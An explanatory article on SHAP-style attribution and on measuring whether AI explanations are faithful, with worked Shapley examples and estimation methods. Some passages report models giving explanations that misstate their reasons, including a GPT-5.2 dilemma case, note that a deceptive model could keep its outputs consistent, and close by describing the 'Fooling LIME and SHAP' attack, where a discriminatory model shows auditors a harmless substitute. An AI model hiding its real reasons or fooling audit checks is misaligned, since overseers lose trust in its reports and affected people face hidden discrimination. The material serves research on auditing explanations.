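# SHAP-style attribution and the measurement of faithfulness in AI explanations

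## What it means for an AI explanation to be faithful

An explanation of an AI system's output is faithful if it reflects what produced that output. The explanation may be a set of numbers, one for each part of the input, or text the system writes to explain its own answer. Either kind can look reasonable and still get the cause wrong. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), one of the most widely used numerical methods, gives each input feature an importance value for a particular prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method. Researchers now test whether SHAP scores are themselves faithful, and also use the scores to check what language models write about their own reasons.

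A language model is a program that continues text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Transparent AI* how the kind of model behind chatbots predicts each token from the ones before it. The calculation uses billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can simply read a reason off them. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that researchers introduced it mainly because it improved the answers. People could also read it as an explanation, but this was a by-product.

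An agent is a language model that works through several steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a booking system and acting on the results. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) calls the full record of a run its trajectory. For each step, the trajectory lists the agent's internal state, the action it took and what it observed as a result. It ends with the agent's final state. Someone debugging an airline-booking agent probably wants to know why it picked the wrong tool halfway through, or why it never recovered from an early mistake, rather than which word of the customer's first message mattered most.

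### Scores and stated explanations

In a hypothetical case, a bank has a language model read loan applications and answer "approve" or "reject". One application lists the applicant's income, existing debt, years in the current job and postcode. The model rejects it and adds that the debt is too high for the income.

An attribution is a set of scores that divides a model's output among its inputs or other parts. If the output is the probability of approval, an attribution might put −0.35 on the postcode, −0.04 on the debt and small positive numbers on the rest. Some methods compute these scores by following gradients through the network, while others mask parts of the input and observe how the output changes. SHAP is a masking method whose scores are Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. Lundberg and Lee designed it so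 that the scores, added to a baseline, sum to the model's output. The scores can have the correct total even if −0.35 does not accurately reflect the postcode's effect.

The sentence about debt is a stated explanation, and with these it matters a good deal when the model writes them. In a post-hoc explanation the answer comes first. Sun gives the two steps as probabilities: the model draws an answer $\hat{y}$ from the input $x$, and then an explanation $z$ from the input and the answer together,

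$$\hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x), \qquad z \sim p(z \mid x, \hat{y}).$$

With a chain of thought $r$ the order is the reverse:

$$r \sim p(r \mid x), \qquad \hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x, r).$$

A post-hoc explanation can't have caused the answer it follows, but a chain of thought can, because the model takes its own reasoning $r$ as input when it produces the answer. The model still conditions on the original input $x$ too, including the postcode, so the answer may depend on $x$ directly rather than on $r$. An agent's running commentary has the same problem. Chaduvula and colleagues treat this commentary as self-report, which may diverge from what drove the behaviour, especially when a tool's result or a memory update dominates the next decision.

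### Faithful, convincing, correct, consistent

Suppose a clerk at the bank resubmits the application with only the postcode changed, and the model approves it. The clerk then restores the postcode and halves the debt, and the model rejects it. The model's explanation, which cited the debt, was fluent, the debt was high, and the bank's policy does mention debt. But the explanation was false as an account of this rejection, and nobody could have discovered that just by reading it.

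*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the standard vocabulary. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that readers will take plausibility as evidence of faithfulness. They describe a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation is how the model reached its forecast. For that judge, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

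They also name Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper as one that conflates the two properties. The criticism has some merit, because part of the paper's evidence for SHAP was a set of user studies in which its scores matched human intuition better than those of rival methods. If a model does something unintuitive, a faithful explanation of it should look odd.

An explanation's usefulness is also a poor guide to its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided.

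The loan case is made up, but Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report a similar real one in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a vehicle kills four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. The model chose to continue, on the stated principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve, so the principle can't have been the only thing that decided its choices. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton also reports explanations that hide the influence of social bias, and explanations of medical answers that mislead about which evidence influenced them.

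Stated explanations can still be useful despite these cases. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models and found that each model's explanations helped other models predict its answers to similar questions. For the best performers, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. But across the 18 models, about 5 to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

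Faithfulness is also separate from the model's accuracy. If a model reaches the right answer for a bad reason, a faithful explanation will contain that bad reason. Wrong answers need explaining just as much as right ones. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against scoring explanations with human-provided correct labels, which bring in people's ideas of what the model should have done. If a credit expert at the bank marks "debt too high" as the correct reason for rejecting this applicant, the expert has assessed the applicant's finances without examining the model's reasons.

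Self-consistency is the hardest of these related concepts to distinguish from faithfulness. Here it means agreement between a model's answer and its stated explanation. For example, the answer "reject" agrees with the explanation "the debt is too high." Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that the tests then offered as measures of faithfulness measured self-consistency, because they compared a model's outputs with each other and did not examine its internal processes. They call self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. An answer and an explanation could match even if they came from different parts of the network that shared few or no parameters. A deceptive model could also keep its outputs consistent deliberately.

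Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "self-consistency" more broadly, to cover any relation that ought to hold among a model's responses to related inputs. They count faithful self-description as a special case that developers could train for. This broader use conflicts with the narrower one less than it seems to. The bank's model passes if the clerk compares only one answer with one explanation, but fails once the clerk checks the explanation against what the model does when the postcode changes. Consistency across many well-chosen inputs is much stronger evidence than consistency within a single reply, though it is still evidence about behaviour, from which we have to infer the process.

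### Why every measurement is a proxy

Scoring an explanation's faithfulness directly would require comparing it with the true reason for the output, which nobody has. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that human judges can't supply it, because people who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Examining the inside of the network wouldn't immediately settle the question either. Parcalabescu and Frank doubt that anyone can yet say how far the parameters behind an answer and those behind its explanation may differ before the explanation stops being faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gives this difficulty as the reason researchers usually look for unfaithfulness in inconsistent behaviour. Developers have had the same difficulty. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's published documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which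 the company wrote that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

The cause of an answer can't be determined from that answer alone. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) demonstrates this by altering a model's stored knowledge in two ways, so that one version has Berlin as the capital of France and the other has London. Both versions should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. To tell which case applies, one has to vary something rather than rely on the answer alone.

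Researchers have found several things to vary or compare, and nearly every benchmark in the field is a version of one of these:

- They remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highly and measure how much the output changes.
- They plant a known answer, for example by adding a hint that pushes the model towards one option, and check whether the explanation mentions it.
- They disturb the reasoning, by cutting a chain of thought short or slipping a mistake into it, and see whether the final answer moves.
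- They give an observer the explanation and measure whether it helps the observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.
- They compare attributions, checking whether the inputs that contributed most to the answer also contributed most to the explanation.

Each of these tests measures faithfulness indirectly and depends on an assumption that can fail. Removing inputs one group at a time makes most sense if the inputs contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg list this among three assumptions behind the field's tests, and they decline to endorse it. If the bank's model rejects applicants only when they have high debt *and* live in a certain postcode, changing either input alone reverses a rejection, so there is no obvious way to say how much of it was due to the postcode. Prediction tests can fail when inputs are correlated. If the model penalises a postcode where most applicants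 with high debts live, an explanation that cites debt will help an observer predict rejections while naming the wrong cause. Testing applicants with high debts who live elsewhere can reveal the error, but only if someone thinks to check the postcode.

If the proxies all tracked one underlying quantity, training a model to do better on one should raise its score on the others. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three small open models and two sets of reasoning questions. Among four tests that disturb the chain of thought, training a model to do better on one improved its score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one question set and 51 of 72 on the other. Some of the improvement carried over, but this is a weak result for closely related tests that are supposed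 to measure the same property.

Even with better tests, an explanation short enough to read will leave out most of the model's computation, so for some inputs it will depart from what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a strictly faithful explanation is a "unicorn" and that researchers should stop labeling whole methods faithful or unfaithful. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended purpose.

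### SHAP as suspect and as yardstick

A SHAP explanation is faithful if the parts it scores highly are the parts that move the model's output, which researchers can test by intervening on them. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes such an experiment on 116 features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into more readable components. The researchers pushed each feature up or down and compared the effects with the SHAP scores. The correlation for how much a feature mattered was modest but statistically significant, at 0.256 in a linear set-up and 0.279 in a non-linear one. SHAP did no better than chance at identifying the direction in which a feature pushed the output.

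SHAP-based tests of faithfulness check whether a model's stated explanation matches the inputs that, according to SHAP, drove its answer. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) presents such a comparison as a direct audit of what models claim about their use of financial data. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), the researchers ask the model whether each feature will have a positive, negative or neutral impact, then compare its replies with the SHAP values. Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP instead compares the input scores for the answer with those for the explanation. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) suggests that such comparisons can reveal when a model's answer and explanation rest on different parts of the input, even if the model does well on tests of whether its outputs agree in meaning or probability.

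SHAP is appealing as a test of a model's explanation because it doesn't rely on the model's own account. Its scores come from running the model on altered inputs and recording the results. Some researchers want to test the reasoning of agents this way for the same reason. But when the explanation and the scores disagree, either could be wrong. If SHAP puts the weight on the postcode and the model writes about debt, the bank has caught an unfaithful explanation only if the scores are right about the postcode. In the experiment on autoencoder features, SHAP failed on direction, which is what the financial study asks its models to report. That failure may not carry over to columns in a loan file, which are different from internal features, but someone has to check this before concluding that the model's answer is the one in error.

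## How a Shapley score is computed

Shapley scores come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in the early 1950s how to divide a group's earnings among members whose contributions depend on each other. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. The company wants to pay each employee for their contribution, but a salesperson may add a lot to the profit when the warehouse staff are at work and nothing when the warehouse staff are absent.

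In Shapley's terms the employees are players, any group of them is a coalition, and the value function $v(S)$ is what coalition $S$ earns. A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the rise in $v$ when that player joins. The Shapley value averages it over all the orders in which the players could arrive:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S:\,i\notin S}w_S\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],\qquad w_S=\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}$$

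Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ players, $i$ is the player whose score we want, and $S$ ranges over every group without $i$, including the empty one. The term in square brackets is $i$'s marginal contribution to $S$. The weight $w_S$ is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$ when the players arrive in random order. This happens in $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the $n!$ possible orders, because the members of $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ orders before $i$ and the remaining players in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders after $i$.

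### A prompt with three sentences

The players can also be sentences in a prompt. Suppose the bank's prompt has three sentences. A is about the applicant's record of repaying loans, B is about income, and C is about the best time to phone. For any set of these sentences, let $v$ be the probability that the model answers "approve" when it sees only that set.

| Sentences present | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
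|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

For sentence A, the formula has four terms, one for each group that A could join (none, B, C, and B with C):

$$\phi_A=\tfrac13(0.30-0.10)+\tfrac16(0.80-0.20)+\tfrac16(0.30-0.10)+\tfrac13(0.80-0.20)=0.40$$

Going through the six orders one by one gives the same result, and gives the other two scores as well:

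| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.40** | **0.30** | **0** |

The scores sum to 0.70, which is the difference between the full prompt (0.80) and the empty one (0.10).

### Four properties that single out the formula

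Many other ways of dividing 0.70 are possible. Shapley proved that only his satisfies four conditions at once:

- **Efficiency:** the scores sum to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, so nothing is left over. Shapley set $v(\emptyset)$ to zero, but a language model produces something even from an empty prompt, so its baseline has to come off the total.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
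- **Dummy:** a player who never adds anything gets zero, as sentence C does.
- **Additivity:** if a bank adds the outputs of two models, it can add their Shapley scores too.

The example shows roughly why only one set of scores satisfies these conditions. Sentence A alone adds 0.20 and B alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.70, so 0.40 appears only when both are present. Additivity lets us treat these three amounts, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.40, as separate games. In the game worth 0.40, C is a dummy and gets nothing, while A and B are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give them 0.20 each. In total, A gets 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 and B gets 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. Any value function can be broken down in this way into amounts that particular groups produce jointly, and the Shapley value splits each amount equally within its group. Additivity is probably the hardest of the four conditions to defend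 as fair, but the proof depends on it.

### Removing one input at a time

There is a much cheaper way to score the sentences. The leave-one-out score is the change in output when one part is removed and all the others stay:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

Leave-one-out takes one run of the model per input, plus one on the full prompt. In the example, A scores 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, B scores 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, and C scores 0. These scores sum to 1.10, but there was only 0.70 to divide. The extra 0.40 is what A and B add only when both are present. Removing either sentence loses all of it, so leave-one-out counts it twice. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) proves that leave-one-out scores need not sum to the amount being divided, using two inputs that are worth 1 together and nothing apart. Each input scores 1, so the scores sum to 2.

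Redundancy causes the opposite error. Suppose a prompt has only two sentences, A and B, which contain the same decisive fact, so that $v(\emptyset)=0.10$ and $v(A)=v(B)=v(AB)=0.90$. Whichever sentence is added first adds 0.80 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a Shapley score of 0.40. Each gets a leave-one-out score of 0, because the remaining sentence still supplies the fact. Judged by the leave-one-out scores, the prompt had no effect, although it raised the probability of approval from 0.10 to 0.90.

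Researchers have found this problem outside prompts too. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test in which leave-one-out scores fall to zero when every agent in a team is given an identical clone. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) proves that in a group of $m$ identical attempts at a problem, Shapley's formula gives each attempt exactly $1/m$ of the group's value.

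Leave-one-out still correctly measures the effect of a single deletion. If the clerk deletes sentence A from the three-sentence prompt, the probability of approval drops by 0.60, and no single deletion produces a drop of 0.40. For this reason, some researchers use leave-one-out as the reference when they judge other methods. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does so partly because the score depends only on the model's outputs, not on how its programmers arranged the calculation. Shapley scores also have this advantage, so the choice between the two methods depends on whether one wants the effect of a deletion or a share of the total.

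### What Lundberg and Lee added

Several groups had already applied Shapley's formula to statistical models, with the input features as players, before Lundberg and Lee published SHAP in 2017. Their contribution was to show that these methods and some apparently different ones all produce explanations of a single form. Each explanation is itself a small model,

$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i,$$

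where $M$ is the number of features, $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, $\phi_i$ is the feature's score, and $\phi_0$ is the output when no features are known. Six existing methods fit this pattern. They include LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered versions of an input, and DeepLIFT, which passes scores backwards through a neural network.

Lundberg and Lee then set three requirements. Local accuracy is the same as efficiency, with $\phi_0$ as the baseline. Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if a feature's marginal contribution is at least as large in a second model as in the first, whatever other features are present, then its score can't be lower in the second model. They showed that only Shapley values meet all three. So any method of this form that isn't based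 on Shapley values, including LIME, must violate local accuracy or consistency somewhere.

The uniqueness result holds only for a given $v$, and choosing $v$ includes deciding what replaces an absent input. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe this decision as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. Two analysts who choose different replacements can get different Shapley scores, each unique for its own $v$.

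Local accuracy guarantees that the additive model matches the true value only for the full prompt and the empty prompt. When only some of the sentences are present, the additive model is an approximation. For the three-sentence prompt, it predicts 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50 when only A is present, but the true value is 0.30.

An input's Shapley score can be far from the effect of deleting it, as one of Lundberg and Lee's examples shows. A model gives a sickness score of 5 to a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 to a patient with both, and 0 to a patient with neither. For a patient with both, whichever symptom is added first raises the score by 5, and the other lowers it by 3. Averaging over the two orders gives each symptom a Shapley score of +1. But removing either symptom would raise the sickness score from 2 to 5. A positive SHAP value therefore doesn't guarantee that removing the input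 would lower the output.

### Estimating the scores by sampling

An exact calculation for three sentences takes eight evaluations of $v$. Each additional input doubles the number, so $n$ inputs take $2^n$ evaluations, which is 1,024 for ten inputs and over a billion for thirty. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) applies Shapley values to models that answer questions about images. Its players are the tokens of the question and the image, and the exact sum is infeasible to compute for inputs with thousands of tokens.

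SHAP values can be computed quickly for some models. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, and fast algorithms exist for decision trees. But Chen and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case exactly. For language models, researchers usually have to estimate SHAP values.

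The most direct way to estimate Shapley scores is to sample random orderings of the inputs. For each ordering, the method starts from the empty prompt, adds the inputs one at a time, and records how much $v$ changes at each step. An input's estimated score is its average change over many orderings. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) traces approximation by sampling to work by Mann and Shapley in 1960.

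The changes within any one order sum to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, so the estimated scores always have the correct total, even when the individual scores are wrong. If the two orders drawn for the loan prompt are A, B, C and C, A, B, the estimates are 0.20 for A and 0.50 for B. These sum to the correct total of 0.70 but wrongly rank B above A. Even with sixteen random orders, about one run in ten would get this ranking wrong.

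A simple remedy is to follow each order with its reverse. For the loan prompt, any order and its reverse average to exactly 0.40, 0.30 and 0, because the only interaction is between two sentences. Real prompts have more complicated interactions, but Chen and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of pairing performs nearly as well as the best available methods in practice.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same 2017 paper, replaces the averaging with a regression. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, set out the procedure in detail:

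1. Evaluate $v$ with no inputs and with all of them. The results fix the intercept, $v(\emptyset)$, and the total that the scores have to reach.
2. Draw a sample of the other subsets. The probability of drawing a subset $S$ is proportional to the Shapley kernel, $\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$, where $\binom{n}{|S|}$ is the number of subsets of that size.
3. Run the model on each sampled subset and record $v(S)$.
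4. Find the scores for which $v(\emptyset)+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i$ comes closest to the recorded values, by least squares, while keeping the required total.

If the sample contains every subset, each weighted by the kernel, the regression returns the exact Shapley values. The loan prompt has six subsets besides the empty and full ones, all with the same weight. The best fit is again 0.40, 0.30 and 0, even though it differs from four of the six recorded values by 0.20. The advantage of the regression is that each run of the model helps to estimate all the scores.

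The kernel favours very small and very large subsets. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, call this choice heuristic and propose picking a subset size at random, with every size equally likely, and then picking a random subset of that size. They prove that a number of evaluations roughly proportional to $n\log n$ is enough for a regression fit close to the best possible. In their experiments, the average error was about half that of the KernelSHAP implementation in the widely used SHAP library. *PolySHAP* (2026) extends the regression with terms for interactions between inputs.

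### What sampling error does to a ranking

People who use SHAP on text mostly look at the top few words, so they mainly need the ranking to be stable. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran KernelSHAP five times on each of 500 restaurant reviews, changing only the random seed, and compared the rankings from different runs. The model was a sentiment classifier based on BERT, a small language model by current standards.

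| Subsets sampled per review | Rank correlation between runs | Top five words in common | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 |

With 200 subsets, a typical number in earlier work, two explanations of the same prediction by the same model shared about one of their top five words. Sampling 25 orders gave a much better correlation of 0.84, but took 184 seconds per review. Every order requires a run of the model for each token. On a second dataset, where the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, 25 orders gave almost the same stability as 8,000 subsets.

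The average numerical difference between two runs poorly predicted whether their rankings agreed. Most words in a review have scores close to zero, so a tiny error is probably enough to reorder them. Stability also fell as the texts got longer, and it had already dropped considerably by 20 tokens. The reviews and the classifier are dated, but a better language model wouldn't fix the instability, because it comes from sampling too few subsets.

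Adding samples reduces the error in estimated Shapley values slowly. For a version of KernelSHAP that is easier to analyse, Covert and Lee prove that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error requires four times as many samples. They also show how to estimate the remaining uncertainty and stop sampling once it is small enough. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) applies statistical tests to the ranking itself, to check whether the top-ranked features belong there. On one dataset, too few of the test inputs gave a stable top two, so the researchers had to use training data.

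If the bank's model writes "debt" and SHAP puts "postcode" first, someone should run SHAP again with a different seed before drawing any conclusion.

### From table columns to text

To use Shapley's formula on a language model, one has to decide what the players are and how to turn the output into a number, because a prompt can have any number of tokens and the answer may run to several paragraphs. A conventional credit model already turns a fixed set of columns in a loan file into one number.

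Using single tokens as players gives the finest detail but requires the most computation. A 300-token prompt has $2^{300}$ subsets. Splitting it into ten sentences reduces that to 1,024, few enough to compute the scores exactly, but a sentence's score doesn't show which of its words mattered. Players can also be image patches or the tools available to an agent, as long as someone can remove them and measure the result.

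When the answer is a single word such as "approve", its probability can serve as $v$, as in the examples above. For longer answers, *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) uses text similarity. It records the model's response to the full prompt, to each version with one token deleted, and to a random sample of other subsets of the tokens. The value of a subset is the similarity between its response and the original one, based on the words they share, with less weight on common words. A token's score is the average similarity for prompts that include it minus the average for prompts that don't. The method then puts the scores on a common scale.

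The similarity score measures how much the response changes, so it can miss a reversed decision. "The application should be approved" and "The application should not be approved" share nearly all their words, so deleting a token might reverse the decision but barely affect the score.

TokenSHAP also departs from Shapley's formula by taking plain averages, without the weights for subset size. If a response appears only when three particular tokens are all present, and $v$ is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise, each token's Shapley value is 1/3. TokenSHAP's averages give 1/4 before the final rescaling, even with every subset included. If the program adds no random subsets, each token is missing from only one of the shortened prompts, so TokenSHAP ranks the tokens as leave-one-out does and would have the same trouble with redundant tokens.

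Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that random subsets improved on this minimal setting only at sampling ratios of about 0.4 or higher. Sampling 40% of all subsets of a 20-token prompt requires more than 400,000 responses.

The TokenSHAP paper tests the method by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether those words score lower than the real ones. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when a language model rated the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no gap, so 0.017 gives some idea of the noise, and TokenSHAP's result is only about twice that.

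Naudot and colleagues address the randomness of language models, a difficulty that table-based models don't have. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same subset can produce different responses on different runs. In the Shapley formula, most values of $v(S)$ appear several times, some with a plus sign and some with a minus sign, and the scores reach the right total only because these cancel. If the program queries the model again each time a value appears, the values may not cancel, and then efficiency fails. The llmSHAP software can store the response to each subset and reuse it, which restores the total and cuts the number of queries from about $n\cdot 2^n$ to $2^n$. Naudot and colleagues warn that this can make the model look less random than it is in use. Averaging several responses per subset makes the scores steadier but doesn't guarantee the total.

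They compared these options by having OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini name a disease from a list of symptoms, treating each symptom as a player. Scores from stored responses stayed closest to the full calculation as the number of symptoms varied, while leave-one-out scores fluctuated. In between was a compromise that computes Shapley values within a moving window of three symptoms and keeps all the others in the prompt. Its running time grew roughly linearly with the number of symptoms, whereas that of the full calculation grew exponentially. Models that reason before they answer need more computation for each query, because they have to reason separately about every subset.

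## What a Shapley score leaves out

Every Shapley score comes from comparing the model's output with a baseline output, and the value function $v$ determines both. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) treat a set of SHAP scores as the answer to "Why this output rather than the average output?" They add that this can be a strange question, since there may be no possible case that would produce the average. An analyst who changes the baseline or the output being measured is asking a different question.

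### What it means for an input to be absent

Employees can stay at home, but a credit model can't run on a loan file that has no debt column. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) gives this as the reason for SHAP's averaging: a classifier needs a value for every feature, so SHAP averages the output over the possible values of the missing ones. Analysts have several ways to fill the gap:

- **Fixed baseline:** they insert a set value, such as zero or the column's mean. In a prompt this could be a mask token, or nothing at all.
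- **Average over the data:** they copy the missing values from other applicants' files, ignoring what they know about this applicant.
- **Conditional average:** they copy the missing values only from applicants who match this one on the known columns.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus et al., 2026) compares eight such rules, including one that draws values uniformly at random from a fixed range.

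Suppose the bank's model has two inputs, debt and postcode, but uses only debt. It outputs 1 (reject) if the debt is high and 0 if it is low. Half of all applicants have high debt and half live in the north of the city, where 90% of applicants have high debt. The applicant in question has high debt and lives in the north.

| Rule for absent inputs | $v$(none) | $v$(debt) | $v$(postcode) | $v$(both) | Debt score | Postcode score |
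|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline applicant with low debt | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Baseline applicant with high debt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the data | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional average | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The conditional average gives a score of 0.2 to postcode, which the model never uses, because postcode helps to predict debt. If the baseline applicant also has high debt, debt scores zero even though the model uses it.

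Kumar and colleagues describe a dispute over whether a feature the model doesn't use should ever get credit. Some researchers want it to get credit, since an auditor looking for discrimination by district would like to know that postcodes carry information about rejections. Others call such credit paradoxical. The second view fits a test of faithfulness better, because the postcode played no part in producing this output.

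Readers can't tell from the name "SHAP" which rule an analyst used. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional average, but their KernelSHAP algorithm assumes that features are independent, so in practice it averages over the data instead.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* raises a related objection, that both versions of SHAP credit "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the thing being predicted. This objection is weaker for faithfulness, because a model may well use such a variable, for example to cancel out noise in another column. If it does, a faithful explanation ought to include the variable.

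Conditional scores also depend on which columns the analyst counts as players. Kumar and colleagues show this by adding a duplicate column. Suppose the loan file also lists the applicant's nearest branch, which matches the postcode perfectly. The debt score falls from 0.30 to 0.23, while the postcode and the branch get 0.13 each. The two location columns together now score higher than the debt, although the model uses neither. Kumar and colleagues credit Frye and colleagues with one repair, which counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If the postcode determines the branch, the branch then gets zero. But the analyst has to know what causes what, and the scores change with how much the analyst knows.

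### Which output to score

When a model's answer is a single word, an analyst can score its probability $p$ or its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Log-odds magnify differences near 0 and 1. Raising the probability from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while the slightly smaller rise from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.40.

This can reverse a ranking. With three sentences A, B and C as players, the gap between A's score and B's is

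$$\phi_A-\phi_B=\tfrac12\,[v(A)-v(B)]+\tfrac12\,[v(A,C)-v(B,C)].$$

Suppose the probability of "approve" is 0.60 with feature A alone and 0.50 with feature B alone, and adding feature C raises these to 0.90 and 0.99. A's Shapley value is 0.005 higher than B's when computed on probabilities, but B's is about 1.0 higher when computed on log-odds. Neither scale is wrong. Log-odds suit someone who cares about the difference between a 10% and a 1% chance of error, while probabilities suit someone who wants to know what moved the model's prediction away from 50%.

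For longer answers, TokenSHAP uses text similarity, which has no direction, so a high score doesn't show whether a token pushed the response towards approval or rejection.

### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

Averaging over the data avoids giving credit to unused features, but it can run the model on impossible rows. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three columns, the third of which is always the product of the first two. To remove the third column, SHAP fills it with values from other rows, which are almost never the product of the first two. Such rows never appeared in training, so the model is extrapolating, and its output still goes into the scores. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two averages a catch-22, because the conditional average avoids impossible rows but requires a separate model of how all the columns relate.

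Text has the same problem. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the usual stand-ins for a missing token, such as zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks, are unlike the model's training data. If removing every third word from a prompt changes the model's answer, this may be because the missing words mattered or because the prompt became gibberish.

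Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, turned this weakness into an attack. They imagine a lender or a court supplier who wants to deploy a discriminatory model $f$ and knows that a regulator will examine it with SHAP or LIME. The attacker builds a second, harmless model $\psi$, and a detector that tells real inputs from the altered ones that explanation methods generate. The deployed model is

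$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data,}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Slack and colleagues altered real records in the way SHAP or LIME does and trained an ordinary classifier to distinguish the altered records from the real ones. A system that uses this detector gives real people the discriminatory decision, while the regulator's software mostly queries a harmless model.

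They tested the attack on records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The hidden model decided purely by race in the first two datasets and by gender in the third. When the harmless model used a single unrelated feature, the attack moved the sensitive feature out of first place in SHAP's ranking for 84% of the defendants, all of the communities and 85% of the loan applicants. It did the same in LIME's ranking for 100%, 100% and 91%.

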